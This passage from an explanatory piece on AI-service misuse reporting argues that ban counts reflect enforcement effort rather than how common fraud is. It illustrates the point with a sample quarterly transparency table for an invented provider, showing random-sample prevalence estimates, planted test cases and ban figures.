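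A count of bans also makes the more careful company look worse. Suppose two providers each have 1,000 fraudsters among a million users, and one catches 900 while the other catches 100. The first would seem to have nine times as much fraud if judged by bans. Random samples of both would show the same rate, 0.1%, and planted cases would show that the first provider is far better at catching offenders. Regulators and journalists should therefore compare companies on the sampled rate and treat ban counts as a measure of enforcement.

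### A minimum quarterly table

A provider would need to publish only one short table for each major kind of misuse, not conversations or the details of its detectors. This example is for fraud at an invented provider.

| Fraud | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Active accounts | 100 million | 120 million |
| Agent hours | 50 million | 90 million |
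| Share of use that the sample can't cover | 8% | 8% |
| Accounts in the random sample | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Fraud cases in the sample | 384 | 390 |
| Estimated share of accounts (95% range) | 0.150% (0.135–0.165%) | 0.152% (0.137–0.167%) |
| Estimated fraudulent accounts | 150,000 | 183,000 |
| Planted cases caught | 120 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Accounts banned for fraud, after appeals | 90,000 | 146,000 |
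| Accounts the old detector would have caught | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Median days from first misuse to ban | 12 | 9 |
| Changes in policy, staffing or detection | None | New fraud detector from the first day |

Bans rose by 62%, but the sample shows that the share of accounts committing fraud barely changed, so a headline about a surge in fraud would have been misleading. The number of fraudulent accounts probably rose by about a fifth, in line with the number of customers, and the old detector's count rose by about the same proportion. The rest of the increase in bans came from the new detector, which also caught more of the planted cases.
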